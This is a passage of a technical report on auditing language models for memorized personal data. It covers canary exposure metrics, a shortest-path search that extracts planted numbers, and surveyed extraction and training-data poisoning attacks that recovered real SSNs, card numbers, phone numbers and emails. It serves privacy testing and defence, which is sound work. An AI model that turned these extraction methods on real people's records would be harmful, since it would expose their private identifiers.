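Each extra bit of log-perplexity halves the string's probability. The raw value is a poor measure of memorization because some strings are easier to predict than others. As Carlini and colleagues point out, any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a lower log-perplexity than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A fair test therefore compares the canary with other strings of the same format.

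In one experiment they planted the number 281265017 and then scored all billion nine-digit numbers. These were among the likeliest:

| Number | Log-perplexity | Probability relative to the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 281265017 (planted) | 14.63 | 1 |
| 281265117 | 18.56 | 1/15 |
| 281265011 | 19.01 | 1/21 |
| 286265117 | 20.65 | 1/65 |

The canary is $2^{3.93} \approx 15$ times as likely as the runner-up, a difference of 3.93 bits. The runners-up are all slight variations on the canary, so even an attacker who picked one of them would have most of the digits.

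The rank of a canary is its place in this list, with 1 for the likeliest. Exposure converts the rank to bits. If the search space contains $N$ values,

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

For nine-digit numbers, a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits, one at rank 1,000 has 19.9, and one in the middle of the list has 1. Without the model, an attacker needs $N/2$ guesses on average to find the number. With the model, they can guess in ranked order and need as many guesses as the canary's rank. Exposure is the logarithm of the ratio of the first count to the second, plus one bit that Carlini and colleagues added to simplify the formula.

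The highest possible exposure depends on the format. It is 29.9 bits for nine free digits but only 19.9 bits for invalid SSNs that begin with 666, so any reported exposure should include the maximum for its format.

A canary can rank first without ever appearing in the model's output. In this experiment, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary began with 2. Completing the sentence with the most likely digit at each step would therefore have missed the canary, while an attacker who could score candidates would have found it.

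### Estimating exposure from a sample

Scoring a billion candidates is feasible for a tiny model but expensive for a large one. Fortunately, the rank divided by $N$ is just the share of candidates that score at least as well as the canary $s$. If $t$ is a candidate picked at random, then

$$\text{exposure}(s) = -\log_2 \Pr\big[\mathrm{Px}(t) \le \mathrm{Px}(s)\big]$$

and the tester can estimate that probability from a sample. If 20 out of 10,000 random numbers do at least as well as the canary, the share is 0.2% and the exposure is about 9.

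Sampling cannot precisely measure the exposure of the most strongly memorized canaries. When a canary scores better than all of a million random numbers, the sample shows only that its exposure is probably above 18. Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the sampled scores. Lower scores are better, so they used the area under the curve below the canary's score to estimate the share of candidates that beat it. The curve closely matched the scores of all billion numbers, and a statistical test on a million of them found no significant difference.

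The fitted estimate can exceed 29.9 bits, the maximum for a true exposure, so it can distinguish a canary that barely leads the list from one that is far ahead. But it depends on the extreme tail of the curve, where even a million samples provide almost no data. A tester with another model or format should plot the scores and check the fit before trusting the estimate.

### Finding the number with a shortest-path search

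An attacker doesn't need to score every candidate to find the likeliest one. The possible numbers form a tree. The root is the text before the number, each branch adds a digit, and each complete number is a leaf. Carlini and colleagues gave every branch a cost of $-\log_2$ of the digit's probability, so that the total cost of reaching a leaf is the number's log-perplexity. The likeliest number is then at the end of the cheapest path, and a standard method for finding shortest routes, Dijkstra's algorithm, will find it:

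1. Start a list that contains only the root, at a cost of zero.
2. Take the cheapest partial number off the list.
3. Ask the model for the probability of each possible next digit, and put the longer numbers on the list with their new costs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cheapest item on the list is a complete number.

The search is fast because adding digits to a partial number can only raise its score in bits. Suppose the lowest score for a complete number is 14.63 bits and the first two digits 94 already score 15. None of the ten million numbers that begin with 94 can have the lowest score, so the search skips them. On a model that had memorized its canary, the search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. It is slowest when the model has no memorized number to find, since a model with no preference among digits could force it to visit nearly every partial number. A tester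 can reasonably set a limit on the search for this case.

Carlini and colleagues used the search to check whether exposure predicts real extraction. They trained many models to the same accuracy, varying how many times they planted a nine-digit canary, and tried to extract it from each. Extraction always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

Both thresholds are above the true maximum of 29.9 because they come from the fitted curve. At an estimate of 31, the curve predicts that about 0.47 of the billion candidates will score as well as the canary, and at 33 it predicts about 0.12. Extraction requires the canary to score better than every other candidate, so it makes sense that it becomes reliable in this range. By the same reasoning, the thresholds for the 666 batch would be around 21 and 23, though nobody seems to have tested this.

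Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that many real attackers lack the token probabilities or surrounding words that the search needs. They designed the search to check that text with high exposure can be extracted from the model.

### Repetition and scale

Google used the test on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Its model had millions of parameters and was trained on emails from millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted phrases of five or seven random words, some up to 10,000 times, among more than a billion training sequences. The model showed no sign of memorizing phrases that appeared only once or a few times. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, which puts a phrase in the top thousandth of its candidates and is far too low for extraction.

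The result was very different for a much smaller translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences. The researchers added an invented SSN to the training data in both languages. After one insertion, the number's exposure was about 10, and after four, the model had memorized it completely.

In both cases, a canary that made up roughly one in 100,000 training examples had an exposure of about 10. The match is partly luck, since the formats differed and small models usually go through their training data many times. Still, it suggests that the number of copies means little except as a share of the training set.

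*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this on larger models. The Hubble models are open, have 1 or 8 billion parameters, and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Among other material, the researchers planted biographies of invented people that included a birth date, an email address and a random ID, and randomly assigned each biography to appear between 0 and 256 times. At the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the smaller ones.

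They also measured how well the log-perplexity of a biography reveals whether it was in the training data. The score is the chance that a biography from the training data looks more familiar to the model than one that was left out, so 0.5 is a coin toss. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the scores were:

| Copies in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
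| 4 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 |

On average, the models barely memorize a biography that appears only once, though the average could hide a few that they did memorize. At 16 copies, an attacker who already had the rest of someone's biography could infer the missing details with close to 100% accuracy from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on less text. An attacker who had only the name did much worse. With many copies, name-only attacks worked better if the copies were paraphrases of one another. A person's SSN may therefore be easier to extract if it appears in a dozen different messages than if it appears in a dozen copies of one message.

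Training settings also affect memorization. Carlini and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. In one of their small networks, exposure rose from 9.0 with batches of 16 to 32.5 with batches of 128, although the models were about equally good at predicting text. Models can also memorize before they have been trained for too long. In another experiment, exposure rose fastest while the model was still improving, peaked when its performance on new text was best, and then fell slightly.

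### Choices that spoil a test

*The Secret Sharer* opens with a demonstration in which Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to a financial news dataset. The model trained on it could complete the number from its first three digits. The result was sound because the model was trained on nothing else, but the same number would be a bad choice today. It is probably the most famous SSN. A wallet maker printed it on sample cards in the 1930s, thousands of people used it as their own, and the story appears on many web pages. A model trained on web text might complete the number without ever being trained on the tester's data.

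Random numbers avoid this problem and make the score easy to interpret. A model may assign some numbers a higher probability than others, but a canary that the tester draws at random and doesn't plant is equally likely to land anywhere in the model's ranking. The chance that it reaches an exposure of $x$ or more is therefore $2^{-x}$, which isn't guaranteed for a number that a person made up.

One canary is not enough because, by the same formula, an unplanted canary has a one in eight chance of an exposure of 3 or more. Among 64 unplanted canaries, the highest exposure would typically be 6 or 7, and a tester who reported only that one would be reporting a leak that doesn't exist.

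*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) tested models that generate artificial patient records. Each record received one of two marker tokens, chosen by coin toss, and the test measured how strongly the model favored the token that had been added. For patients outside the training data, the model often strongly favored one token, but it was wrong as often as it was right. The average across these patients was close to zero, as expected for records the model had not seen, but a single patient's result could have looked like strong evidence of memorization.

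Every test also needs held-out controls, which are canaries drawn the same way but left out of the training data. If they score above chance, something has gone wrong, perhaps because the numbers were not random or a copy ended up in the training data.

The canaries must also survive until training. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) warns that a data holder who can easily spot the canaries could filter them out, which would make the test meaningless. With SSNs, a filter that checks the format rules would instead mask real numbers but let through impossible ones that begin with 666, and the test would then exaggerate the leak. Software that removes duplicates may also reduce sixteen copies of a canary to one. The tester should count the canaries in the final, cleaned training file.

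### Canaries that are easier to detect

Developers of large models have often planted strings of random tokens, called canaries, and concluded that their models memorize little. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests underestimate the risk, because real attackers target whatever the model remembers best. They looked for canaries that a model memorizes more easily.

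Each of their canaries was an ordinary piece of text followed by a secret, usually a single token. They planted 500, held back another 500, and fine-tuned ten models, training each on every planted canary about once. They then tried to tell the two groups apart, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-back canaries as planted. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, they identified 4.2% of the planted canaries when the secrets were random tokens and 49.6% when the secrets were new tokens, absent from the model's earlier training.

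New tokens did better than random ones on nine of the ten models, but worse on Llama-3.2-1B (28.2% against 44.2%). Pairs of tokens that are unlikely to occur together beat random tokens on all ten, though usually by a smaller margin than new tokens did. A tester who wants a worst-case figure should probably try several designs.

These percentages measure detection, not extraction. The tester already has the canary and only checks whether it was in the training data, which is much easier than recovering an unknown number. The designs also don't transfer directly to SSNs, because digits are common tokens and a canary containing rare tokens would no longer look like an SSN. But the detection rate on the smallest GPT-2 model rose from 4.4% to 24.8% when secrets grew from one random token to eight. An SSN takes several tokens, so it should be easier to detect than a single random token.

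Detection rates were much lower when Panda and colleagues trained on and scored every token of the text instead of only the secret. For new-token canaries on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rate fell from 49.6% to 13.2%. The researchers attribute part of the drop in a related experiment to noise from scoring the ordinary text before the secret. A tester can at least remove that noise by scoring only the digits.

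A canary can also be too strange for a model to learn. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A model fine-tuned this way may not have the capacity to learn strings that look nothing like normal text. They therefore had a language model write the canaries with its randomness turned up, which gives text that is odd but still mostly grammatical. They found that the best degree of oddness increases with the number of added parameters, and that it is lower for reconstructing text than for detecting whether the text was in the training data. This is a reason to test SSN memorization with random digits placed in normal-looking messages.

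Unusual canaries are also a poor test if a company plans to release only text the model has written. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that such canaries have little influence on that text, so a test that uses them could make the release look safer than it is.

Testers cannot plant invented numbers once training is over. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi, 2025) suggests using random strings that are already in common training sets, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. Their formats are known, so a tester can generate as many controls as needed. Most real SSNs would not work as well, because the older ones are partly predictable from a person's date and place of birth.

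### Whether the model can copy the number

The most relevant experiments for the support desk are in Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, from OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to classify questions from bank customers. To 64 of the questions they added an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference, which the model had to repeat in its answer. Four digits allow 10,000 values, so the highest possible exposure is 13.3. The reference was missing from the input whenever they measured exposure:

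| Copies of each canary | Condition during training | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | number visible in the question | below 1.2 |
| 16 | number redacted from the question | 13.3 |
| 4 | all canaries have four copies | 3.4 |
| 4 | other canaries have different numbers of copies | 13.3 |
| 8 | first fifth of training, constant learning rate | 3.7 |
| 8 | last fifth of training, constant learning rate | 13.3 |
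| 8 | first fifth of training, falling learning rate | 8.8 |
| 8 | last fifth of training, falling learning rate | 1.3 |

The biggest contrast is between the top two rows. This kind of fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and answers and trains the model to predict only the answers. If the number is in the input, the model can learn to copy it without memorizing it. After 64 copies, the median was still close to 1, the value for a number the model has never seen. If the number is missing from the input, the model can produce it only by linking it to the customer's name and the rest of the text.

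Careless data cleaning may therefore increase memorization. Suppose a company masks the SSN in Dale Pruitt's message but overlooks the agent's reply, which quotes the number back to him. The model then has to predict a number missing from its input, the condition that led to the most memorization. Masking the number in both places, or even in neither, would probably be safer than masking it only in the message. Training on whole messages as plain text carries a similar risk, because the model has nothing to copy a number from the first time it appears. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure for visible numbers as a guarantee, and they did not test prompts designed to extract the numbers.

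Models sometimes retain late training data best, but this can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Wei and colleagues found that in Hubble, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had left no measurable trace by the end. In the OpenAI experiments, models retained late canaries best only when the learning rate stayed constant. When the rate fell during training, as it does in many real runs, the last canaries left almost no trace because the adjustments were small by then. A test run should therefore use the same schedule as the real one and spread its canaries through the data as real SSNs would be.

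The two studies also seem to disagree about whether planted texts affect one another. Wei and colleagues compared models trained on all the planted material with models trained on only one kind, such as biographies or book passages, and found almost no difference. In the OpenAI experiments, adding other canaries raised the median for four copies from 3.4 to the maximum. This is probably because those canaries all shared one format, so training on the frequent ones may have taught the model to link names with codes in general. Hubble's comparison would have missed such an effect because it always kept the biographies together.

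### A canary test for support messages

For the support desk, a workable test might use 300 invented messages like Pruitt's, each with its own name and a random number from the 666 batch. The tester would randomly choose 100 to leave out, 100 to plant once and 100 to plant four times, with different wording each time. That adds 500 messages, or about 1% of a training set of 50,000. Adding many more could change the model, since Wei and colleagues cite evidence that performance can suffer when repeated text exceeds 3% of the data.

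After training, the tester gives the model each message up to the number and ranks the 989,901 possible values by probability. Each run gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so about 100,000 runs are enough to find one canary's exact rank without fitting a curve. The test is worth repeating with only the customer's name in the prompt, as in a targeted attack.

For each number of copies, the results should include the median exposure, the share of canaries at rank 1, and the share the model prints when asked to continue the text. If none of the 100 canaries planted once reaches rank 1, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be 60 people in a training set with 2,000 real SSNs.

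The tester must also decide whether to plant the canaries in the model that customers will use. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, because the test then applies to that exact model and the company doesn't have to pay for a second training run. But if canaries with many copies make a model better at remembering rare ones of the same format, they might also make it better at remembering real SSNs. Nobody appears to have tested this. Until someone does, it seems safer to plant canaries with many copies in a separate training run.

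## What was recovered from models trained on real personal data

Carlini and colleagues built a shortest-path search to extract planted numbers. In models trained on real emails, it also recovered one of six real SSNs and two of four payment card numbers. These ten cases are the most direct evidence on whether real numbers of this kind can be extracted. Later tests are much larger, but researchers can rarely obtain real SSNs, and most of the results concern email addresses, phone numbers and names.

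### How the tests work

A true-prefix test gives the model the exact text that came before the number in the training data and takes the most likely token at each step. For Dale Pruitt, the prompt would be his message up to "social is". The test is quick and gives the same answer every time, but it assumes the attacker already has most of the message. It also allows only one guess, so it misses any number that the model ranks second.

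A sampling test assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the people in the data. The tester generates thousands of texts from short or empty prompts and looks for strings that also occur in the training set. Recall is the share of the training set's strings that appear in the output, and precision is the share of the output's strings that occur in the training set. With 2,000 SSNs in the training set, an attack with 5% recall and 30% precision would produce 100 of them, mixed with about 230 false ones.

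A tester can also insert each candidate value into the sentence and see which one the model assigns the highest probability. The candidates may be every value the format allows, as with canaries, or a short list that the attacker got elsewhere.

Rates from these tests can't be compared directly, since a number can rank first among all candidates and still never appear in the output.

### Real SSNs and card numbers in the Enron emails

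A US regulator investigating the energy company Enron released several hundred thousand emails between its employees, some of whom had emailed SSNs and card numbers. Carlini and colleagues removed attachments, quoted replies, automatic messages and company-wide mailings, then trained a separate small model for each employee who had sent at least one SSN or card number. Each model learned from between 1.7 and 5.6 megabytes of one person's email and predicted text one character at a time.

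The table gives the exposure of each number. The third column estimates how many candidates are at least as probable as the true number under the model. This estimate is the total number of candidates divided by 2 to the power of the exposure. The total is a billion for SSNs and 10¹⁵ for cards, which excludes card numbers that fail the check formula because an attacker can discard them.

| Number | Exposure (bits) | Candidates at least as probable | Extracted? |
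|---|---|---|---|
| SSN | 32 | 0.2 | yes |
| SSN | 22 | 240 | no |
| SSN | 16 | 15,000 | no |
| SSN (two of them) | 13 | 120,000 | no |
| SSN | 10 | 980,000 | no |
| Card | 52 | 0.2 | yes |
| Card | 48 | 4 | yes |
| Card | 36 | 15,000 | no |
| Card | 29 | 1.9 million | no |

The extracted SSN had an exposure of 32, estimated from the fitted curve. In that range, extraction of planted numbers went from impossible to reliable. For the card number with an estimated exposure of 48, about three other valid card numbers should have scored at least as well. The search still found the right one, so the estimate is probably off by a few bits.

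Some of the numbers that the search missed are still at risk. An attacker who could check guesses would need about 240 to find the SSN with an exposure of 22. By comparison, Acquisti and Gross's predictions of SSNs from dates and states of birth usually failed even after 1,000 attempts.

The lowest exposures are harder to interpret. A random number that was not in the training data has about a one in a thousand chance of reaching 10 bits, but these numbers were not chosen at random, and there were no held-out numbers to compare them with. A model trained on one person's email might assign higher probability to certain digits because they are common in the email's phone numbers and prices. That could add a few bits to an SSN's exposure, though probably not ten.

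Six SSNs are also too few to estimate a leak rate reliably. With one success in six, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The conditions favored memorization too, since an SSN makes up a far larger share of one person's mailbox than of a web collection. The result is most relevant to a company that trains a small model on a small set of private messages. The extraction took at most a few hours on local machines, and Carlini and colleagues caution that an attacker querying a remote service would need longer.

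### GPT-2 and the first tests on fine-tuned models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2 without a list of secrets to look for. According to AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (2021), they generated many texts from short prompts, then filtered them for signs of memorization. They found hundreds of memorized passages, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT, including some contact details, so the problem was not confined to research models. Neither attack can show what share of the phone numbers in the training data was at risk, because both started from the models' output.

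To measure that share, researchers need to know the training set. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European human rights cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They defined three games for the attacker. In extraction, the attacker samples from the model without knowing anything about the texts. In reconstruction, the attacker has a training sentence with a personal detail masked and tries to restore it. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. These are the success rates against GPT-2-Large, which has 774 million parameters:

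| Game | Court cases | Enron emails | Healthcare reviews | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (recall) | 23.0% | 7.2% | 13.6% | near 0 |
| Reconstruction | 18.3% | 12.7% | 1.7% | near 0 |
| Inference, 100 candidates | 70.1% | 50.5% | 28.3% | 1% |
| Inference, 500 candidates | 51.0% | 34.1% | 15.6% | 0.2% |

The reconstruction figures are for people's names, and the extraction figures appear to be as well. The attack also extracted 14.1% of the case numbers in the court data. Case numbers are closer to fixed-format strings than names are, but each one probably recurs within a judgment, which makes it easier to learn.

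Choosing the right answer from 100 candidates takes 6.6 bits of information, while picking one SSN from all valid ones takes 29.7. A 70% success rate in the inference game is therefore weak evidence that a search through every SSN would succeed. The result matters more if the attacker has a short list. For example, someone with a stolen payroll file of SSNs but no names could use the model to work out which one belongs to Pruitt.

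Reconstruction worked much better when the attack used the words after the masked name. Lukas and colleagues generated 64 candidate names from the model, put each into the sentence and kept the one that made the whole sentence most probable. On the Enron emails, this recovered 15.3% of names from GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, compared with 2.2% when the attack only continued the preceding text. When the right name was among the candidates, the attack chose it about 70% of the time. For SSNs, 64 samples would rarely include the right number unless the model had memorized it quite strongly, so the shortest-path search is a better way to find candidates.

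Lukas and colleagues also found that a detail appearing twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often, and that some details leaked after appearing only once. Generating more text recovered more of the real details (higher recall), but a smaller share of the details generated were real (lower precision). On the court cases, precision fell from 50% after 500,000 tokens to 30% after 4 million.

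### Phone numbers in the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile. Subramani and colleagues ran a true-prefix test on each of the 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers they had confirmed by hand in the Pile, using up to 80 tokens of the original text. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the strings exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

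Most of these were email addresses. The published percentages imply that the set contained 142 phone numbers, 61 without the country code and 81 with it. The last column combines them:

| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 2 of 142 (1.4%) |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3 of 142 (2.1%) |
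| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3 of 142 (2.1%) |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 2 of 142 (1.4%) |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 6 of 142 (4.2%) |

The share of email addresses that a model reproduces rises steeply with size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Phone numbers show no clear trend, and the difference between two and six successes could easily be due to chance. An email address often contains the person's name and employer, which the preceding text may already mention, but that text gives no such clue to most of the digits in a phone number.

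The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to SSNs. The phone number rate of 4.2% is a better guide, though with so few numbers the true rate could be between about 2% and 9%. Even 4.2% may be too high for SSNs in web text, because businesses repeat their phone numbers across many pages and few people do that with an SSN. However, an attacker who could score candidates might have recovered more of the phone numbers.

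The largest model got the area code right for 12 of the 61 phone numbers without a country code, and the other seven digits right for only two. Subramani and colleagues count the area codes as a risk because an area code indicates where someone lives. But the model may have inferred many of them from a town or address in the prompt, in which case those matches are not evidence of memorization.

To study the effect of training time, they used a similarity score,

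$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{|s_2|}$$

where $s_1$ is the model's output, $s_2$ is the true string and $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. For the largest model, the average score was about the same after 70,000 training steps as after all 143,000. It fell when the prompt was shorter, but was still 0.34 with ten tokens. Two unrelated phone numbers written in the same style also share some characters, so a score of 0.34 does not mean that the model has memorized a third of a number. The steady average shows that the models were already reproducing such strings halfway through training, but it can't show whether more phone numbers became fully extractable later.

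### Phone numbers after fine-tuning on emails

The highest recovery rates for real phone numbers come from fine-tuned models. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two open diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron emails for five passes. Diffusion language models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. In the main test for phone numbers, they gave the model a 100-token passage with only the number masked. This represents an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps from a court-ordered release.

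| Model | Tokens of the number right | Whole number right | At most two tokens wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B before fine-tuning | 38.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| LLaDA-8B after fine-tuning | 63.3% | 28.9% | 41.3% |
| Dream-7B before fine-tuning | 42.2% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Dream-7B after fine-tuning | 67.2% | 35.8% | 47.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the models almost never got a complete number right, so guessing and clues in the passage can't explain the later results. They did get 38.5% of the tokens right, probably because punctuation and area codes are easy to predict. Fine-tuning raised that share modestly, to 63.3%, but it also made more than a quarter of the numbers fully recoverable, which a tester who reported only the share of correct tokens could miss.

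The rates of 28.9% and 35.8% are close to a worst case. When the models were given only the first 50 tokens of the passage and had to generate the other 50, recall for phone numbers fell to 1.8% for LLaDA and 3.3% for Dream. The models and training data were the same, so the more than tenfold difference came from what the attacker knew. Repetition probably helped too, since a phone number in an email signature can recur in many messages. A customer's SSN that appears only once would be harder to recover.

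LLaDA recovered 40.5% of masked email addresses and Dream recovered 10.8%, but Dream recovered more phone numbers. Testing only email addresses would therefore have wrongly suggested that LLaDA recovers more phone numbers too.

Ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, are not necessarily safer. Wang and Asokan also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the Enron emails. Given only the text before the address, LLaMA-2 recovered 35.9% of email addresses, LLaDA 16.3% and Dream 2.9%. Generating 16 candidates and choosing among them using the text after the address raised LLaMA-2's rate by 14 percentage points.

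Later training may not overwrite the numbers. Wang and Asokan tested this by training the fine-tuned LLaDA on general instructions and answers. Recall for email addresses fell in all four tests, but recall for phone numbers stayed about the same or rose slightly in three of them. They suggest that the new training changes how the model handles ordinary language, including the names in email addresses, but leaves short strings of digits mostly alone. If they are right, an SSN would survive this kind of training too.

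### When an attacker can add to the training data

In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can add harmless-looking sentences to the training data before the model learns the secrets. The secrets were invented strings, usually of 12 digits, presented as card numbers, SSNs, phone numbers and similar details. In the standard setting, the researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Enron emails containing two copies of one secret.

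With about 50 added sentences, the attacker recovered all 12 digits about 10% of the time. The success rate rose to as much as 80% when the attacker knew more about the text around the secret and the secret appeared more than once. Without the added sentences, the attack never succeeded. Each rate comes from at least 100 separately trained models. If the attack without added sentences was tested on about as many, its true success rate could still be up to 3%.

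Model size and training time mattered more here than they did for phone numbers in Pythia. The attack worked better on a model with 6.9 billion parameters than on smaller ones, and better on a fully pretrained model than on one a third of the way through pretraining. A second copy of the secret raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points. The attacker recovered 21-digit numbers at most 1% of the time when they appeared once, but nearly 20% of the time when they appeared twice. Since shorter secrets were easier to recover, a nine-digit SSN should be at greater risk than the 12-digit numbers in the main experiments.

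To save computing time, Panda and colleagues allowed an extraction attempt after every training step. This favors the attacker, since a real one would usually see only the finished model. But their scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers, and in failed attempts the model often produced the first six to nine digits correctly. Knowing the first six digits of an SSN would leave at most a thousand possibilities.

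The attack is relevant to the support desk because anyone can message the desk. If the company trains on incoming messages without reviewing them, outsiders can add text to the training data. A canary test on clean data would not measure this risk.

### Names and dates in hospital records

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied personal details, mainly names, that a model does not need for its task. In their largest real dataset, a model learned to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. The personal details appeared in the summaries but not in the plans.

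In the strictest test, Llama 3.2 1B continued from the true preceding text and produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. With the first letter of each name as a hint, correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but each total included only 15 different names. Over repeated training runs, the fine-tuned model averaged 46 correct answers and 14 different names. Fine-tuning made the model repeat certain names more often without exposing more people.

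A synthetic set of financial documents shows why such tests need the original model as a baseline. The model got 3,402 names right before it was fine-tuned on the documents and 3,601 afterwards. Most of the correct names must therefore have come from clues in the text or from guessing, so the second count alone would greatly overstate the leak.

The results for dates and postal codes need the same caution. Szep and colleagues found that models sometimes reproduced fewer of them after fine-tuning on real records than before. This does not show that fine-tuning protects dates, because dates and postal codes have few plausible values. Many of the original model's hits may have been lucky guesses, and fine-tuning may have changed what it guessed. Lucky guesses are so rare for SSNs that a similar drop would be undetectable.

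Szep and colleagues' findings on repetition differ from those of Lukas and colleagues. The number of times a name appeared in the hospital records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the attack extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. Szep's team suspects that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. Model size also had a mixed effect. Larger models produced more correct names even before fine-tuning, but in the strictest test fine-tuning lowered the count from 13 to 8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51 to 40 for Gemma 3 12B. A tester therefore can't assume that the most repeated numbers or the largest model will leak the most.

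### How one person's data affects another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that one person's privacy risk can change when a company adds or removes someone else's data. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and other models on text containing Enron email addresses, each of which appeared once. They then generated text from 25,000 short prompts and searched it for the addresses.

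The attack could not extract some addresses soon after the model trained on them, but could extract them later, after the model had trained on other people's addresses. These made up up to a third of the memorized addresses and totaled 177 across the experiments. Shared names seem to be the main cause. When Borkar and colleagues removed the later training text that contained the same names and repeated that stage of training, the attack could extract only 10 of the 177.

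Doubling the number of addresses in the training set raised the number extracted from 57 to 283. Addresses already in the set also became easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5. Removing data could also expose people. When the researchers deleted every address they had extracted and retrained the model, the same prompts produced new ones. After four rounds, no more addresses came out.

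Borkar and colleagues tested no card numbers or SSNs. The effect may be weaker for SSNs because random digits contain no shared first names. However, the OpenAI canary experiments suggest that training on many strings of one format can make a model better at remembering others in that format. A company that updates its model every month should therefore test the SSNs from all earlier rounds, as well as the new ones, after each update.

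## Deciding whether a number in a model's output is a leak

An SSN in a model's output may have come from the training data, from the prompt, from a document the system looked up, or from a lucky guess. It is a verified leak only if it was in the training data and nothing else on that list explains it. A tester can ask six questions about each string, roughly in this order:

1. Is the format valid? Strip hyphens and spaces, then discard anything that breaks the SSN rules (or, for planted numbers, the rules of the test batch).
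2. Is it in the training data? Search the final training file for the nine digits, with and without separators, and read every hit, because the same digits may sit inside a longer order number.
3. Does it belong to the person named in the output? Compare the whole training record, since two customers can share a name.
4. Did the prompt give it away? Look through the conversation for the number, for part of it, or for facts such as a birth date and state that make an older SSN easier to guess.
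5. Would a model that never trained on the number say the same? This takes a control, described below.
6. Did the system look it up? Check the logs for web searches, retrieved documents and saved notes about the user, then repeat the prompt with all of these switched off.

A number that came from a lookup can still be a serious privacy problem. But if an assistant found Dale Pruitt's SSN in the support desk's search index, retraining the model won't help, and the company has to fix the index.

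### How many matches to expect by chance

Suppose a model prints 10,000 different valid strings shaped like SSNs, and its training set contains 500 real ones. If the outputs were uniform, the earlier formula for accidental matches would give

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 500}{888{,}931{,}098} \approx 0.0056$$

Only about one such test in 178 would produce a match by chance, so even a single match would be good evidence of memorization. A match with the right name attached would be stronger evidence, because a random SSN is 500 times less likely to belong to one particular customer than to anyone in the set.

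This works only with a strict matching rule. If the tester also accepted strings with one wrong digit, the expected number of accidental matches would rise to about 0.46. Nearly 500 of the 10,000 outputs would share their last four digits with someone in the training set by chance, so counting those as partial leaks would be a mistake.

The bigger problem is that models don't pick digits uniformly. Let $q(v)$ be the probability that a model prints the value $v$ without ever having trained on it. For $s$ outputs and a set $T$ of real numbers, the expected number of matching outputs is

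$$s \sum_{v \in T} q(v)$$

and a few large values of $q$ can dominate the sum. If someone typed 123-45-6789 into a form that ended up in the training set, and the model would print that sequence once in a thousand outputs anyway, it accounts for ten matching outputs by itself. Counting each value once limits the damage but doesn't remove it.

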